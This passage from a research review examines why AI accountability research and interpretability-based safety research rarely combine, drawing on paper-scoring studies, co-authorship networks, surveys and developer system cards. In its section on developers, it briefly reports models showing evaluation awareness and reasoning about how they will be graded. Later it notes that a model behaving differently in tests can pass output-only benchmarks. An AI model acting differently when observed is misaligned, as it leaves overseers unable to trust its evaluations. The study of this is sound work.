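Mahale proposes leaving the choice of analysis open and measuring how many analyses agree. A company would list the defensible analyses, with a published source for each option, and report what share of them supports its statement. A regulator that tolerates a share α of dissent would accept the statement only if at least 1 − α of the analyses supported it. With α at 20%, a statement would need 80% support, but the most common statement about GPT-2 small had 41.1%. The regulator would not have to decide which method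 is right, but it would need to check the list, because a company could fill it with near-identical analyses that favour its statement.

Outsiders may lack the computing power to reproduce internals evidence for large models. Mahale ran 1,320 searches for circuits, but on a very small model. Barez and colleagues report that training one circuit-tracing tool can take thousands of GPU-hours on a model with 9 billion parameters. The example budget in Seth and Sankarapu's pilot is one day on one chip. With that budget, a verifier could rerun the developer's chosen analysis but probably couldn't run enough alternatives to find out whether the choice of analysis had determined the result.

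## Why accountability work and internals research are rarely combined

Few researchers in the accountability tradition use circuits or sparse autoencoders, so they seldom encounter disputes about how reliable these methods are. Three studies have measured how separate accountability work and internals research are, by scoring papers, mapping co-authorship and asking researchers about their work.

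### Scoring the papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh based their finding that 95.4% of papers are disengaged from the other tradition on two scores, each from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper deals with the other tradition's positions. A paper that never mentions the other tradition gets 1, and a paper mainly about the relationship between the two gets 4. The integration score measures how far a paper joins the concerns of both. A paper that stays within its own field gets 1, and a paper that builds a joint method or proposal gets 4. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the papers and assigned the scores. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four groups:

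| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of accountability papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Coexistence papers connect the two sets of concerns but hardly discuss the other side's views. Confronting papers reject the other side's framing, for example by arguing that fears about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack.

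Low scores show that a paper doesn't take up the other tradition, but they don't establish the deliberate refusal that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe. There is little reason, for example, to discuss redress in a paper on making image classifiers resist noise. Also, 40% of safety papers and 25% of accountability papers mention the other field at least once.

To check the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves scored the 172 papers that the model had first put in one of the three small groups, plus 100 disengaged ones. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own score if convinced. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures are not an independent check because they had seen the model's reasons.

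The sizes of the small groups are therefore uncertain, and ten misplaced papers would change the size of the bridging group by a sixth. The 95.4% share of disengaged papers is more robust, because even if the model had missed engagement in 3% of those papers (about 100), more than 92% of the collection would still be disengaged.

How the researchers assembled the collection may matter more. They sorted papers by venue, so a FAccT paper counts as accountability work even if safety researchers wrote it. Several safety researchers, for example, helped write the 2024 FAccT paper arguing that auditors need more than a model's outputs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out the framing of "sociotechnical AI safety" because they found its practical meaning unclear. They call that framing a natural candidate for bridging, so their count may be too low.

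### Which methods cross over

Most mechanistic interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, appeared only in the safety papers. Autoencoders as a broader class appeared in both collections. Accountability researchers use them to study bias in a model's representations, and safety researchers use them to find interpretable concepts. Both fields also use older explanation methods, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most influenced the output.

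Methods for transparency, explainability and interpretability featured in 18.6% of disengaged papers, but in only 3.4% to 9.7% of the papers in each of the three small groups, which together contain 163 papers. The 3.4% represents just two papers in the bridging group. The opposite pattern might be expected, because researchers in both traditions worry about opaque models. However, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the many categories compared, so it may be due to chance.

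Between 36% and 41% of the same papers did discuss a category of risk that includes inaccessible automated decisions, compared with 27% of disengaged papers. They apparently raise opaque decisions as a problem more often than they offer a method for examining them.

Papers that bridge the two traditions most often deal with values. About 31% of bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, such as whose values a system should follow, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. No bridging paper dealt with robustness against attacks or unusual inputs, which 20% of disengaged papers covered. Both differences were statistically significant.

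### Who writes with whom

The same people can work in two fields even if the papers in each field don't discuss the other, so Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 216 keywords. They then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442.

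Of these, 609 (9.5%) matched keywords from both the safety list and the ethics list. "Interpretability" and "explainability" were on the safety list, while "algorithmic bias" and "algorithmic audit" were on the ethics list. A paper that used interpretability to study bias would normally be among the 609, but so would one that mentioned distributional shift and data privacy. The share of papers that combine interpretability with accountability is therefore probably well below 9.5%.

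Roytburg and Miller then mapped the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. The share was lower for specialists: 73.5% of safety specialists' collaborations were with other safety specialists, and 68.2% of ethics specialists' were with other ethics specialists. The overall figure is higher than both, so it cannot be their average, and it was probably calculated by treating authors with mixed records differently. Because more than half of the authors had mixed records, the two lower figures are a better guide to how often specialists collaborate within their own specialism.

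The researchers also counted the steps between authors, with each step linking two people who had written a paper together. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics specialist were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels in the same network were shuffled at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics specialists were connected within five steps, so an ethics specialist was slightly more likely to be connected to a safety specialist than to another ethics specialist at that distance. By seven steps, the gap between the two communities was no longer statistically significant.

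Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact depends on very few people. The 5% of authors with the most collaborators lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two communities. (The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the results are for authors.) When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%. A few people with many collaborators connect almost everyone in this network, whatever their subject, so we can learn little from the concentration about the divide between safety and ethics.

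### What developers publish

AI companies should find it easier than anyone to combine accountability work with internals research, because they have their models' weights, their own interpretability researchers and records of how people use their products. Interpretability is a large part of their published safety research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found that 19 of the 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 were on mechanistic interpretability. The review covered only research meant to prevent large-scale misuse or accidents, so it cannot show whether the companies also used interpretability to study bias.

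System cards, the reports developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, give a more recent picture. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used internals evidence to study evaluation awareness. Reviewers linked this awareness to a choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, which cheema notes was up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's earlier analysis of the representations behind destructive actions also dealt with a danger typical of the safety tradition.

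The Mythos 5.2 card covers alignment risk and "safeguards and harmlessness" in separate sections, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in turn in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes harm to users in terms of the model's responses. It reports that the model responds more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests, some taken from real use and some written by people trying to provoke harmful answers. It also reports that the model applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI relies on behaviour alone for these harms, because a short overview might well leave out an internals method the company had used.

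In an update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warned that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. The card also covers cases in which the model reasons about how it will be graded, which OpenAI identifies from the model's written reasoning.

How Anthropic releases its models shows why a developer needs both kinds of evidence. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A probe trained on the shared weights would apply to both products, but the danger to the public also depends on Fable's safeguards and on how well Anthropic vets applicants for Mythos.

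### Why so few researchers combine them

The two traditions may be separate partly because their researchers study different questions. If so, papers that engage with the other tradition should cluster around shared questions, and their concentration on values fits this. But this can't be the whole explanation, because researchers in both traditions also worry about opaque models, yet they have very rarely used interpretability together.

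Another possibility is that each side rejects the other's evidence. Bo and colleagues tested this for one side only, by surveying researchers about studies with human participants. Respondents rated how much various barriers had affected their own work of this kind, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

| Barrier to research with people | All respondents | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
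| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Doubts about usefulness or robustness | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Effect on publication | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Technical and sociotechnical researchers both rated doubts about whether human studies are useful or robust at 1.1. They differed much more on uncertainty about methods, which technical researchers rated 1.9 and sociotechnical researchers 0.9. Technical researchers in this sample therefore seem to avoid human studies more because they don't know how to do them than because they doubt their value. However, people who reject human studies outright may have ignored the survey.

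The 17 interviews add some evidence of distrust. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. But several technical interviewees criticised their own field for reducing complicated harms to a single score. One said that the hardest part of the work was defining a bad output, and that in their own research they had assumed somebody else had already done so.

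A third explanation is that money, time and institutions limit how much researchers work across the two areas. If so, researchers should want to do more of this work than they do, and the survey supports this. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers all rated human studies as more valuable than their current practice would suggest. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI.

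Supervisors also influence what junior researchers study. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared mainly about benchmark scores, planned to include sociotechnical questions in a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. Such pressure can determine what an individual researcher studies, though respondents as a whole ranked effects on career and publication last.

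The co-authorship data also fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if researchers stayed apart because they were interested in different questions. Bo and colleagues did not ask about work in the other direction, so their results help explain why safety researchers rarely study people, but not why accountability researchers rarely study activations.

Developers' control over access does not seem to be the main reason accountability work and internals research are rarely combined. Researchers have had open models for years, yet circuit analysis is still rare in accountability papers. Karvonen and Marks needed no developer's permission to edit the activations of four open models in their hiring experiment. Delaney and colleagues point out that improving interpretability techniques does not require the largest models, and think academics may be particularly well suited to the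 work. Restricted access does explain why outsiders have published so little about the internals of the newest closed models.

Immature methods are a more plausible obstacle. If accountability researchers were waiting for reliable tools, they would use older explanation methods but not the newer ones, which is roughly what the papers show. Safety researchers use the newer methods anyway, perhaps because they need less certainty. They can use a suggestive circuit to decide what to test next. An auditor who accuses an employer of discrimination needs a finding that the employer's experts can't easily overturn, and two defensible analyses can produce different circuits. But adoption would also be slow if accountability researchers had never learned the newer methods, and none of the three studies can distinguish between these explanations.

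A shortage of time and money has the most direct support as an explanation because researchers reported it, though only for studies with people. Lack of access is the weakest general explanation. The other explanations probably reinforce one another, since someone who trains in one tradition learns its questions and methods together and meets few people who could teach the other.

### The case for staying apart

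Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging the two communities on particular problems, but do not think the communities or their philosophies should necessarily merge. Separate communities can pursue different lines of inquiry without first agreeing on priorities. Open confrontation can also be useful by revealing whose evidence a field treats as authoritative and which problems attract funding.

Teams that work independently are also less likely to miss the same faults. Suppose two teams examine a hiring system, one by studying the model's activations and the other by interviewing rejected applicants, and each misses 30% of its faults. If their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 9% of the faults (0.3 × 0.3). If both start from the same mistaken definition of unfairness, they may miss the same faults, and together they could miss as many as 30%. Teams that work closely together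 may come to share such assumptions.

Unequal power is another reason for caution. Roytburg and Miller describe a common worry in the accountability tradition that attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from people AI already harms. A joint programme could make this worse if the richer partner chose the topics. Bo and colleagues interviewed researchers, most of them recruited at one conference. One said of the conference that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another described the conference's attempts to connect the two sides as superficial.

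Pressure to combine methods can also produce bad research. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", which means adding human participants to make a study look valid without designing it well enough to answer its question. The same could happen with interpretability if auditors added a probe to a fairness report because a regulator expected one.

Separation also has drawbacks. Researchers in one field may rediscover ideas the other already has, and problems that need both kinds of expertise may get no attention. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers outside the disengaged group on whether AI systems that are safe individually remain safe together. One such problem arises when employers all screen applicants with the same model.

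### What evaluations can prove

The most promising shared problem is what conclusions an evaluation can support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read the 163 papers outside the disengaged group and sort their arguments into 15 themes. The most common theme, that safety claims need adequate evidence, appeared in 53 of the 71 accountability papers and 70 of the 92 safety papers, about three quarters of each. No person independently checked this coding, and the papers are a small and unusual part of both fields, so the figures don't show what most researchers think.

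Accountability researchers and safety researchers both criticize measurements that have not been shown to measure what they are supposed to. Accountability researchers object that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they measure, and that measuring a model's outputs does not measure their effect on people. Safety researchers object that a probe meant to detect truthfulness may detect something else, such as whether a sentence contains a "not".

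Safety evaluation and benchmarking was the most common topic in this theme. It appeared in two thirds of the coexistence papers but only about half of the bridging ones. Many researchers therefore work on the same problem without discussing the other side's answers.

Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks. One example would require a model both to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past its safeguards) and to treat groups fairly, which would expose cases where improving one made the other worse. But both parts would score only outputs, so a model that behaved differently in tests could still pass, and the result would not show what happens to users. They also propose using mechanistic interpretability in accountability audits, and using participatory methods to decide which human values a model should serve. These proposals would make better use of what each field knows than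 shared benchmarks would.

Safeguards that help one group and harm another are a good subject for such work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Weidinger and colleagues, who noted that methods for reducing toxic language had biased models against marginalised groups. Suppose a company's filter blocks harmless posts written in a minority dialect. Speakers of the dialect could decide which posts are abusive. Interpretability researchers could then replace the dialect information in the filter's activations and see whether its decisions change. If they do, the company knows what to repair. After the repair, the site's records would show whether the filter was still blocking harmless posts.

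The accountability tradition could also contribute more to research on audits of advanced AI. Of the 38 bridging papers from the safety side, 13 discussed the knowledge and legal authority that public oversight needs, including audits and incident reports. Only 1 of the 21 bridging papers from the accountability side did, although audit and redress are among that tradition's main subjects. These numbers are small, but safety researchers who design such audits could use advice from people who have studied what happens when people try to contest automated decisions.
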